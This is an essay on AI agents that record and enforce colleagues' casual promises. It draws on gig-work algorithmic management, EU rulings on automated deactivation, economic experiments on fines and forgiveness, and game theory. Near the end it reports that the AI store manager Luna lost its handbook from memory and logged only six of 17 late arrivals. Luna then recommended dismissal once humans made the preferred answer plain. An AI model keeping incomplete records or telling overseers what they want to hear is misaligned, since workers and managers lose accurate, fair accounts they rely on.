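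This protection depends on an accurate record that Maya can see herself. *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something* quotes an April 2026 order in which a US federal judge refused to consider a meeting transcript because nobody had tried to show that it was accurate. If only Maya's manager can open the record, it protects the manager instead of her.

People should also know that they are being recorded. In *Should your AI notetaker be in the room?* (Blanche, 2026), an AI ethicist who values notetakers for keeping track of commitments tells everyone about the recording at the start of a meeting and offers to take notes by hand instead. This seems unusual. In the survey reported by KEYT, only 35 per cent of workers who had encountered a notetaker said somebody always asked their permission first.

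These arguments mostly support keeping a record, the mildest level of enforcement. A record lets Maya prove that her manager promised her a week off, and it doesn't require an agent that reports every late set of slides. A team could store each promise where only the person who made it and the person who received it can see it, and leave it to those two to bring it up.

### How to measure the net effect

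The share of promises that people keep can be a badly misleading measure, because it can rise while they keep fewer promises. Suppose a team makes 100 promises a month and keeps 80. Once it starts using an agent, it makes 60 and keeps 57. The share has risen from 80 to 95 per cent, but the team now keeps 23 fewer promises a month and breaks 17 fewer.

The agent has helped the promisees only if a broken promise does them more than 23/17 (about 1.35) times as much harm as a kept one does them good. If a kept promise is worth 5, the harm from a broken one must exceed about 6.8. The team is worse off if most broken promises do 4 units of harm, like Maya's failure to check the slides, and better off if many do 30, like the one about the figures for the client meeting.

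Even this calculation leaves out help that people give without promising it. Maya may still check Tom's slides without telling him beforehand. He gets her comments but can't plan around them. Researchers would need to count the help people receive as well as the promises they hear.

The best test would randomly assign whole teams to have no agent, one that only records promises, one that also sends reminders, or one that also reports failures. Assigning individuals wouldn't work well, because an agent in a shared channel affects everyone who uses the channel. Large experiments in real workplaces are feasible. *Nudging Attention to Workplace Meeting Goals* describes one with 361 employees and 7,196 meetings at a technology company, which tested whether short surveys before meetings made the meetings more effective. It found no statistically significant improvement, although employees said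 they had become more aware of their goals.

That experiment lasted two weeks, which would be too short here. Some researchers cited by Penney expect chilling effects to fade as people get used to surveillance, but a team might need months to learn which remarks get people into trouble.

It would be hard to count promises in the teams without an agent, because recording their conversations might also discourage people from making promises. Researchers could instead give every team a confidential weekly survey asking what help colleagues had offered, what help people had received, and what problems they had when help didn't come. The survey would also pick up promises made in the corridor. The researchers should report junior staff's answers separately, because an average could hide that people with little control over their time were worse off.

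## What automated management of gig workers shows

Ride-hailing and delivery companies have penalised people for missing small commitments for more than a decade. Their software assigns jobs, tracks who does them, rates the workers and can cut off those who fall short. This is called algorithmic management. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Their experience provides far more evidence about penalties than office chat does.

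### How accepting a ride becomes an enforced commitment

A driver who accepts a ride promises to collect a particular passenger. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) describes how Uber enforced these promises, drawing on nine months of studying drivers' online forums and on interviews with several drivers. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request and usually couldn't see the destination. They could cancel a trip that turned out to be too short to be profitable, but Uber tracked their cancellations. It expected drivers to accept a high share of requests, such as 80 or 90 per cent, and to cancel few of the trips they had accepted, with a limit of 5 per cent in San Francisco in 2015. Drivers who missed these targets risked deactivation, or losing access to their accounts.

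A 5 per cent limit on cancellations lets a driver who accepts 40 trips in a week cancel two of them. Suppose she cancels three, one because the group is too big for her car, one because the address doesn't exist and one because she has a flat tyre. Her cancellation rate is then 7.5 per cent, although most people would excuse all three. Uber has since changed its rules, and in the United States it now mostly rewards high acceptance rates instead of closing accounts over low ones.

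Deliveroo used a milder penalty in Italy, where riders booked shifts in advance. Riders who reliably turned up and worked at busy times could choose the next week's shifts first, and the others chose from what was left. A rider who missed a shift kept their account but could get less work.

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin reviewed research on such systems in *Algorithms at Work* (2020). They found that software directs workers by restricting and recommending what they do, evaluates them by recording and rating their work, and disciplines them by rewarding some and replacing others. An agent that keeps a list of Maya's promises does only the recording. If its developers added a reliability score for each colleague, it would also do the rating, and a manager could use the scores to assign the interesting projects. Maya's employer could end up with something close to Deliveroo's system without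 deciding to penalise anyone.

One advantage of rates over penalising each failure is that they let everyone miss a few commitments without explaining why, so a driver with an embarrassing medical problem can cancel a trip and tell nobody. But the allowance is the same for everyone, and someone with a bad month will use it up quickly.

### Penalties that ignore the reason

Workers often complain that they can't give these systems an excuse. Rosenblat and Stark found that drivers who wrote to Uber's support staff often got template replies that didn't address their problem. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's booking system unlawfully penalised riders for missing work even when they were sick or on strike.

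Deliveroo's software treated late cancellations alike, whatever the reason. But the company corrected a rider's record in two situations, an accident during a shift and a fault in the app. The court concluded that Deliveroo could take reasons into account when it wanted to. Software can deal with excuses if somebody decides which ones count and gives people a way to report them, and Deliveroo had done so only for problems it already knew about.

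Simet and Bacciarelli cite the most recent figures on deactivation, from a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third of the workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. If these workers are at all typical, many people lose income over unfounded accusations.

The survey can't give an error rate for deactivations in general, though. Some people who were wrongly deactivated may never have appealed, and some who were cleared may have been given the benefit of the doubt. A survey of gig workers may also miss people who lost an account and left gig work. The figures cover every reason for deactivation, including suspected fraud, so they don't show how often platforms are wrong about missed commitments.

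### How workers respond

Workers soon learn what the software counts. In *Working with Machines* (2015), Lee and colleagues described drivers who wanted to earn an hourly guarantee without giving rides. The software sent requests to the nearest car, so these drivers parked between other drivers' cars. They were online and available, as the guarantee required, but rarely got a passenger. Drivers also used online forums to discuss how the software worked and what it penalised.

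Kellogg and colleagues list other responses, including ignoring the software's recommendations and negotiating with customers directly. People could easily negotiate over casual promises too. A driver who doesn't want a trip can ask the passenger to cancel it, which keeps the cancellation off her record. Similarly, if a deadline becomes inconvenient, Maya could ask Tom to mark her promise as released. Tom may find it hard to refuse a colleague whose record is at stake, so penalizing her could put pressure on him too.

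In Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A high acceptance rate can therefore include rides that drivers should have refused.

Others quit. Cook, Diamond and colleagues found in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (2021) that more than 60 per cent of new Uber drivers in the United States stopped driving within six months. Many probably left because of the pay or for another job, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of penalties, but it does suggest that leaving is fairly easy. Maya can't leave her team's channel without leaving her job, so she is more likely to stay and say less.

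### When editors could challenge a bot

People put up with automated judgments more readily, or at least respond to them more usefully, if they can change how the software works. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a study of this on Wikipedia, where some volunteers write the articles and others remove vandalism. Jason Thatcher and four co-authors published the study in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026.

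In 2010, Wikipedia was introducing ClueBot, a program that could automatically undo edits that looked like spam, profanity or deliberate misinformation. It caught about 70 per cent of the edits identified as vandalism. That figure doesn't measure how many good edits it removed by mistake, which would bother honest contributors.

The researchers analysed several weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the bot's approval process. Contributors objected to a program having authority over their work. They couldn't argue with the bot, but they could raise objections with the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could take them to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Over time, its error rate fell.

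This is one case from 2010, and the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the objections, since developers often improve their software anyway. The people who joined the debate were probably more confident and more committed to Wikipedia than the average contributor, and none of them stood to lose income.

The committee may be the most important difference from gig work. A driver who thinks a cancellation limit is unfair usually can't reach anyone who can change it. An office team is closer to Wikipedia in this respect, because a dozen colleagues can meet and agree that the agent should stop tracking lunches. That works only if someone on the team can change the agent's settings and the employer allows it.

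### What a human reviewer has to do

Gig companies often answer complaints about automated penalties by saying that a person checks the penalties. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether such checks were enough in the case of four drivers who had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person.

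According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, Uber said that its software flagged suspicious behaviour using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. The court didn't accept this for three of the drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its staff had influenced the outcome, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side.

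Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) quotes the court as finding that human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The staff worked at an office in Kraków, and Uber hadn't made their qualifications clear. Worker Info Exchange, which brought the cases, describes all four drivers as "robo-fired", but the fourth lost this part of the case. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found it plausible that a person really had been involved.

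The fourth driver's case also shows how limited this protection is. Interviewing a driver makes the decision a human one but doesn't ensure that it's correct, because a company could interview every driver and still follow the software's advice each time.

In this case and two related ones, the court also ruled that the companies had to disclose the factors behind an automated decision and roughly how much weight each had, in enough detail for the person affected to understand the reasons. They couldn't withhold everything as a trade secret. Metikoš discusses these rulings in a Dutch case note, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023). Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

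But the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's privacy regulator adopted in 2020. The EU's Court of Justice moved closer to that reading in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if somebody else relies heavily on the score.

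In August 2026, the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings with no human involvement. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the case covers events from 2018 to 2022. Uber disputes much of this and plans to appeal. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and software never made a permanent deactivation decision. It also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

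Some of the suspended drivers had plainly promised to complete trips by accepting them, but Uber's systems classified those promises as insincere. A trip log can't show directly what a driver intended. A driver who moves slowly towards a passenger may be hoping that the passenger will cancel, or she may be stuck behind a bus. If software can't reliably tell these cases apart even with a continuous record of the car's position, an agent shouldn't try to work out from a few chat messages whether Maya ever meant to send the figures.

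### New rules on explanation and review

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes further than the Amsterdam court did. Only a human may restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that software makes or supports, which covers the cases Metikoš was worried about. The platform must give them a contact person to discuss the facts with. If it suspends them, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. Workers can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

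The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which EU countries had to pass by December 2, 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver (reported in Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Around ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws covering parts of the directive. Unions fear that some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). In the other 23 countries, workers must for now rely mostly on the GDPR and existing national law.

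The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted a treaty on gig work on June 12, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. The treaty, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), takes effect 12 months after two countries ratify it, so it can't be in force before June 2027.

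| | GDPR | Platform Work Directive | ILO Convention No. 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Software may not make seriously harmful decisions alone, with some exceptions | A human must decide on any suspension or account closure | "Appropriate human involvement" |
| Explanation | Reasons for fully automated decisions | Reasons for decisions that software makes or supports | Written reasons on request for significant adverse decisions |
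| Review | A right to human intervention and to contest the decision where an exception applies | A reply within two weeks | A review "as appropriate", without unreasonable delay |
| State of play in December 2026 | Applies across the EU | Four countries met the deadline | Not yet in force |

The convention's wording gives governments wide discretion. A critique on the website Bot Populi points out that platforms don't have to disclose what part people play in supposedly automated decisions. After the Amsterdam case, that looks like a serious omission, because a worker who can't find out what the reviewer did would struggle to show that the review was symbolic.

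### What doesn't carry over to casual promises

Holding people to their commitments is much easier for a platform than for an agent listening to Maya and Tom. A driver accepts a ride by tapping a button, the app logs the time and her position, and she knows that her pay depends on the trip. A remark like "We should get lunch soon" comes with no explicit acceptance, no record of time and place, and no pay at stake.

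Performance rates also don't transfer, because people make too few casual promises. Suppose a platform flags anyone who completes less than 90 per cent of their jobs in a month. A driver who accepts 200 trips and has a 95 per cent chance of completing each one will fall below the limit about 0.1 per cent of the time by bad luck. Now suppose Maya is just as reliable but makes ten promises a month. She falls below 90 per cent if she misses two, and the chance of that is:

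1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.09

Over a year, she has about a 66 per cent chance of at least one such month, so a score based on so few promises would mostly measure luck. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but one illness or urgent project can easily make her miss several promises at once, which would make bad months look even worse.

The person waiting is different too. A passenger is usually a stranger who needs a car now, and another driver can often take over within minutes. Passengers can't negotiate with each driver, so the company has good reason to set one rule for everybody. Tom, by contrast, knows Maya, can ask what happened and can decide that tomorrow is fine. An employer that copied the platforms' fixed rules would hold any delay past a set threshold against Maya, even if Tom was willing to forgive it.

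Finally, the legal procedures fit large penalties better than small ones. Written reasons and a two-week review make sense for someone who has lost an income. They are unnecessary for a private reminder about slides, and Maya would probably find them more annoying than the reminder.

### What does carry over

Like gig workers, people whom an AI agent holds to their commitments need a hearing, and the need is probably stronger for casual promises. Platform software records that a driver accepted a job and usually whether she did it, yet companies still penalised people who had good excuses. Detecting promises more accurately wouldn't have helped those workers. An agent that also has to infer whether Maya promised anything, and whether Tom already has the figures, can make more mistakes.

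The agent should hear Maya's explanation before it tells anyone else. A platform can restore a driver's account and repay lost earnings, but the agent can't make Maya's manager forget a report that she let Tom down. The agent should also let her answer in her own words. A menu with "ill", "too busy" and "forgot" would repeat Deliveroo's mistake of recognising only the excuses its designers had thought of.

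One objection is that a hearing makes people disclose private matters to software. If Maya missed the deadline because she was at a clinic, she may not want that in a record her manager can open. She should only have to write that something came up and that she will talk to Tom. The agent can hold back its report until she has, and it doesn't need to judge whether her reason was good enough.

An agent can easily provide an explanation if its developers plan for it. Maya should be able to see her original message, how the agent interpreted it and why it classified her commitment as unmet. She can then point out that she read the figures to Tom over the phone.

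Reversing a decision is more complicated here than on a platform, because the power to do so is split between two people. Tom can release Maya from the promise, and only he can say whether he still wants the figures. He can't withdraw a bad mark that their manager has given her, but the manager can. A proper review of a penalty therefore has to include both Tom and the manager, and any correction should reach everyone who saw the original report.

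The review also has to be real. In the earlier example, an agent raised 37 flags a week and 19 were wrong. A manager who approved all 37, however senior, would be giving the kind of review the Amsterdam court called symbolic. Employers can check for this by comparing the share of flags that reviewers overrule with the share found wrong in a careful check of a few cases.

Employees like Maya currently have weaker legal rights to all this than gig workers in the four countries that met the deadline. The Platform Work Directive doesn't cover ordinary office staff, although Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* argues that the risks of automated management aren't limited to platforms. In the EU, the GDPR would help Maya if the agent docked her pay by itself. It is less clear whether it would help if the agent only sent a report and her manager decided. After the Schufa ruling, that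 would depend largely on how heavily the manager relied on the report.

The directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems to process workers' private conversations, including those with each other. This rule would change these products far more than any right of appeal. A delivery company in a country that has adopted it would find it very hard to run an agent that searched riders' chats for promises. Maya's employer could still switch one on in her team's channel, subject to general privacy and employment law.

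## When an agent should overlook a broken promise

Noon has passed, and the agent has checked everything it should. Tom still wants the budget figures, and Maya confirms that she hasn't sent them. She has broken her promise, but that doesn't settle whether anybody should press her about it. People let many small failures like this go, for reasons that an agent could easily confuse.

### Five reasons for letting a promise go

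| Reason | What happened to the budget figures | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Justification: breaking the promise was right | A colleague collapsed, and Maya spent the morning with her at the hospital | Almost anyone who knows the facts |
| Excuse: Maya couldn't help it | The finance system was down until one o'clock | An agent, if it can see the outage |
| Triviality: the failure hardly matters | The figures arrived at 12:04 | Tom, though an agent can guess |
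| Forgiveness: Tom doesn't hold it against her | Maya put the job off, missed the deadline and apologised | Only Tom |
| Forgetting: nobody thinks of it again | Tom's meeting moved to next week, and the figures slipped his mind and Maya's | Nobody, because nobody decided anything |

The philosopher J. L. Austin separated justifications from excuses in the 1956 lecture *A Plea for Excuses*. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but doesn't accept full responsibility. The hospital visit gives Maya a justification, because she chose to go and would be right to do it again, whereas the outage gives her an excuse, because she had no say in it. After the outage, an agent can reasonably ask when the figures will be ready. If she is at the hospital, it should leave her alone and tell Tom that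 he needs another source.

Many excuses are only partial. If the finance system failed at 11:50 and Maya hadn't started, the outage explains why she was late but not why she had left herself only ten minutes. An agent with access to the system's logs could confirm the outage, but to work out how much of the delay was her fault, it would have to examine how she spent her morning, which is much too intrusive for a late set of figures.

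The agent can't judge whether a delay is trivial just from how late Maya was, because that also depends on Tom's plans. Four minutes probably make no difference to a one o'clock meeting, but they would if he had to forward the figures to a client at noon.

In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001), the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues that people who forgive still regard the act as wrong and the other person as responsible for it. So if an agent told Maya after the outage that Tom had forgiven her, it would imply that she had been at fault. Forgiving her also wouldn't release her from her promise, since Tom can forgive Maya for missing the noon deadline and still want the figures by three.

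When an agent stops pressing Maya, it shouldn't imply that Tom has forgiven her, for instance by sending "No worries" on his behalf without asking him.

Maya may not notice whether Tom has forgiven her or merely forgotten about the figures, since nobody is chasing her in either case. But if he has only forgotten, he could remember on Friday and be annoyed. Had he forgiven her, he would have little reason to bring it up again. People forget many small grievances without deciding to, and an agent that keeps every promise on file prevents that.

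### When a penalty makes lateness acceptable

Enforcing every promise regardless of why it was broken is harsh and can produce more of the behaviour it is meant to prevent, though an employer might prefer it.

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) studied parents in Israel who collected their children late from day care, which meant a teacher had to stay behind. They counted late parents at ten centres for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parent came more than ten minutes late. Over the next twelve weeks, late pick-ups at those centres roughly doubled, while there was no such rise at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine, lateness stayed at the higher level until the study ended a few weeks later.

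The usual explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy cheaply. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, call this explanation "intuitively powerful", but a count of late parents can't show what they were thinking. The fine may also have reassured parents who had vaguely feared that the centre would refuse their child, by showing them that the worst it would do was charge them 10 shekels.

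Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) note in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* that the original study had only weekly averages for each centre, so it couldn't distinguish parents who had started coming late from those who already came late and now did so more often.

Fines don't always backfire. In a French city that fined late parents, lateness had fallen after a year. The city had involved parents in the planning, justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, and based the amount on how late parents were and how much they earned. It could also exclude a child as a last resort. This suggests that the size of a fine and the reasons given for it matter a lot, though this was only one city and it did all of these things at once.

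If an agent charged Maya $5 for late figures, she might feel that she had paid for the delay and owed Tom no apology. If an employer dropped the charge after a month, the old habits might not return. But Maya and Tom know each other better than most parents know day-care staff. That could make her more reluctant to treat his time as something for sale, though it also means they have more goodwill to lose.

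Controlling people can reduce their goodwill even when there is no fine. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave students 120 points and let them pass any number to a partner, who received two points for each one given. Before the student chose, the partner could impose a minimum or leave the amount open. When the available minimum was 10 points, students passed an average of about 23 if the partner left the amount open and about 17.5 if the partner imposed the minimum. Imposing a minimum of 5 lowered the average by more. With a minimum of 20, the extra points from the least generous students roughly made up for what the others held back.

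Most of the students who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. In 2012, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the versions with the two lower minimums, using 476 participants. They mostly found the same reaction, but it was usually too weak to cancel out the benefit of imposing a minimum. So the resentment is probably real, but the original experiment probably exaggerated its effect.

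It may matter to Maya who turned the agent on. If Tom sets it to chase her at noon when she has never been late, she may reasonably conclude that he doesn't trust her. She will still send the figures, but perhaps without the explanatory note she would have added. A default that applies to the whole team should offend her less, since it doesn't single her out.

### Unenforced contracts and automatic tickets

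People who expect to go on working together often leave even written contracts unenforced. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). When something went wrong with an order, they usually telephoned the other company and sorted it out, often without mentioning the contract. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about cancelling orders expected to be free to cancel as long as they covered the seller's major expenses, though lawyers would have called many of these cancellations breaches of contract.

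The businesses did care about broken promises, but they rarely needed the courts, because a supplier that kept failing would lose orders and get a bad name. Tom is in much the same position. Maya knows he can get his figures from somebody else if she lets him down too often.

People are less likely to overlook a broken promise if their patience may count against them later. In a 1996 study of how grain traders settle disputes through arbitration, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found that traders often accepted deliveries that didn't quite match the contract while a relationship went well, but wanted the written terms to apply if it broke down. She argued that traders would become less flexible if arbitrators treated past flexibility as a change to the contract. An agent could easily make this mistake. Suppose Tom is owed figures by noon once a month and accepts them late three months in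 a row. If the agent infers that he no longer minds, he loses his deadline because he was patient, and next time he may insist on punctuality.

Software also needs a definite rule for how much to overlook, and programmers write very different rules. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers, working separately, to automate the enforcement of speed limits using the same record of one car's speed over an hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while at the other extreme the driver got a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

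Shay and colleagues asked some of the programmers to follow the letter of the law and others to follow its intent. A third group worked from a detailed, legally reviewed specification, and its programs agreed more closely but still differed.

Programmers have far more room to disagree about a casual promise than about a speed limit, which is a single number they could compare with the car's measured speed. If Maya sends the figures at 12:40, an agent that checks every ten minutes from noon could record four failures, one late delivery or, with an hour's grace, nothing at all. Each is a defensible reading of "by noon tomorrow". The developers should therefore choose the grace period deliberately and tell users what it is, because otherwise whoever writes the loop will set it by accident.

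### Forgiving mistakes in repeated games

Game theory can show what people lose under unforgiving enforcement when they sometimes fail by mistake. Suppose that every week Maya and Tom each decide whether to help the other. If both help, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because in any single week each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both help than if they both refuse.

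A player who follows strict tit-for-tat helps in the first week and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players help each other every week, and average a payoff of 3 a week, until one of them slips. Suppose Maya and Tom both play this way, and Maya forgets to help one week. The next week Tom refuses to help her, while Maya helps him because he helped her the week before. The week after that, she refuses and he helps. They keep alternating, which lowers their average to 2.5 each, until one of them makes another mistake.

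The next mistake is as likely to make things worse as better. If the player who was about to refuse helps by mistake, they go back to helping each other. If the player who was about to help refuses by mistake, they both refuse from then on. Another mistake will end the mutual refusal, but only return them to taking turns helping and refusing.

With rare mistakes, each of these phases lasts equally long on average, and every second one consists of taking turns. In the long run, the players therefore spend half their time taking turns, a quarter helping each other and a quarter refusing:

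½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Making mistakes rarer only slows the decline. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the expected payoff still falls from 3 to about 2.58 by the fiftieth week.

Generous tit-for-tat avoids most of this loss. A player who uses it always repays help with help but overlooks a refusal with probability g. If g is too low, feuds drag on, and if it is too high, refusing becomes profitable. Write T for the payoff from refusing while the other helps (5), R for helping each other (3), P for both refusing (1) and S for helping alone (0). Per Molander showed in 1985 that the best value is:

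g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

Each expression in the brackets rules out one way of exploiting a forgiving player. If Maya refuses once and then goes back to helping, she gains T − R = 2 in the week she refuses. The next week, Tom retaliates with probability 1 − g, and she loses R − S = 3 if he does. Refusing gives her no net gain on average as long as 2 is no more than 3(1 − g), so g can be at most 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

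Now suppose she always refuses. She gets 5 when Tom overlooks it and 1 when he doesn't, an average of 1 + 4g. Helping would get her 3, so refusing is no better as long as g is at most 1/2. The other limit, 1/3, is lower, so Tom should overlook one refusal in three. If they both do this and each move still has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, they average about 2.97 instead of 2.25.

People who play such games for money also tend to do well by being patient. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had a computer sometimes reverse players' choices, in some versions up to one time in eight. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended. Where the payoffs made lasting cooperation possible, the successful players didn't retaliate after the first defection. Many also tried to cooperate again after punishing someone.

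Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber later let players see what their partners had intended, in *It's the Thought That Counts* (2015). Cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors, and most players responded only to that intention. This is good evidence for finding out why Maya broke her promise before anybody responds. But the computer reported intentions truthfully, and Tom would have only Maya's word for what she intended. The players were also strangers who couldn't talk to each other, so they needed forgiveness in situations where Maya could have apologised.

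### Whether people would take advantage

But if Maya knows the agent will overlook her first failure, she can plan on it, and the same game shows that she would benefit. Suppose Tom retaliates only after two refusals in a row. Maya can then refuse every other week without being punished. Her payoffs alternate between 5 and 3, averaging 4, while Tom's alternate between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5. An agent that gave everybody a fixed allowance of free failures would encourage people to do the same.

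Generous tit-for-tat avoids the problem because nobody can predict which refusals a player will overlook, but it is a poor model for an office. If Maya and Priya were each a day late and the agent reported only Priya because of a random number, Priya could fairly complain. The figure of one in three also depends only on the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and nobody knows the equivalent numbers for Maya and Tom.

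An agent can instead base its leniency on the reason for a failure and the harm it did, neither of which Maya can easily arrange in advance. She can't schedule an outage, and if she invented one every month, Tom would probably notice. The agent can also overlook each failure without hiding a pattern. If this is the fourth late set of figures in a row, it can mention that to Maya, and Tom can look it up.

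The objection is stronger when a lot depends on the promise. If Maya abuses Tom's patience over lunches and comments on drafts, he loses little and can stop counting on her. If he has moved a client meeting because of her promise, one false excuse could do much more harm. An agent should therefore be less lenient when the potential harm is greater, much as it needs more certainty before it takes a more severe step.

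### An AI manager that lost track of its own policy

A worker at a San Francisco shop seems to have taken advantage of a lenient AI, although much of the leniency was accidental. The AI research company Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models, a $100,000 budget to open a shop and hire staff. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), under the handbook Luna wrote, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

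One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder, the employee once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone, and Luna, the AI store manager, formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway.

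The case became public on August 14, 2026, when Andon Labs published a post about it and *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported it in TIME. Accounts differ on what happened before the dismissal. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes several months of escalating warnings and extra training, and The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* also mentions progressive warnings.

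In Andon Labs' own, less orderly account, the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, and Luna routinely forgave the lateness. Staff then told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". The company acknowledges in the post, quoted by Pirate Wires (2026), that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

According to TIME's report, as summarised in LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a human manager had made clear that the company wanted it. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that a staff member told Luna about previous warnings.

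The version from Andon Labs and TIME is more convincing. If Luna had spent months working through the steps of its own policy, it probably wouldn't have proposed a formal warning as the next step. Even The Next Web says that Luna had taken no contractual action, so any earlier warnings were probably informal. People at Andon Labs, the worker's legal employer, reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Luna had suggested that a conversation would be best.

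A lenient manager knows the rule and how often someone has broken it, and decides to let it go. Luna accepted the late arrivals one at a time, and LobsterBlog reports that it told staff "no worries". But it no longer had the handbook in mind and had logged only about a third of the worker's late arrivals, so it never decided to make an exception to its policy. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much earlier. A good human manager would also have given a clear warning much earlier, while the worker could still act on it.

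The worker couldn't tell whether Luna had forgotten the policy or was being lenient until somebody reminded Luna of it. Then a rule that nobody had been applying counted against them all at once. After 17 late arrivals, they can't have been entirely surprised, and the shop had stayed locked for hours while customers came to the door. But an agent could do the same thing to someone much less at fault. Suppose a software bug stops it from following up on Maya's promises for two months. When the developers fix the bug, the agent finds nine old entries and reports them all to her manager on the same morning.

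Contract law sensibly lets someone who has overlooked a missed deadline set a new one by giving reasonable notice. In the English case *Charles Rickards v Oppenhaim* (1950), a customer ordered a new body for a Rolls-Royce. The builders missed the delivery date, but the customer kept asking for the car, so he could no longer rely on that date to reject it. He then gave them a final four weeks, and they missed that deadline too. The Court of Appeal held that four weeks was reasonable notice and that he could refuse the car.

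An agent could follow the same rule. If it has let promises slide, for whatever reason, it should tell Maya that it will start following up again and count only promises broken after that. Giving notice would also let Tom be patient without giving up the deadline, which addresses Bernstein's worry about the grain traders. He could accept late figures for months and still go back to insisting on noon, as long as he told Maya first.

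Luna went from a warning to dismissal after its human manager had made the preferred answer fairly obvious. A manager who asked an office agent whether Maya was "really reliable" might get a similarly agreeable answer. Strictness varies between models. Andon Labs replayed the scenario and found that the most advanced models would have reached Luna's verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. In its tests of trade-offs between staff and business, according to LobsterBlog, GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol with the business 74 per cent of the time. An employer who switched models could get a stricter agent without changing any policy.

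Andon Labs calls the dismissal "a single event". It also concerned paid shifts under a written policy, which are very different from casual promises. Luna had some authority to excuse lateness because the company had made it the manager. An agent that follows up on Maya's promise to Tom has no such authority unless Tom gives it some.

### A procedure for overlooking

There is no formula for when to overlook a broken promise, but an agent can take these steps before doing anything more severe than sending a private reminder.

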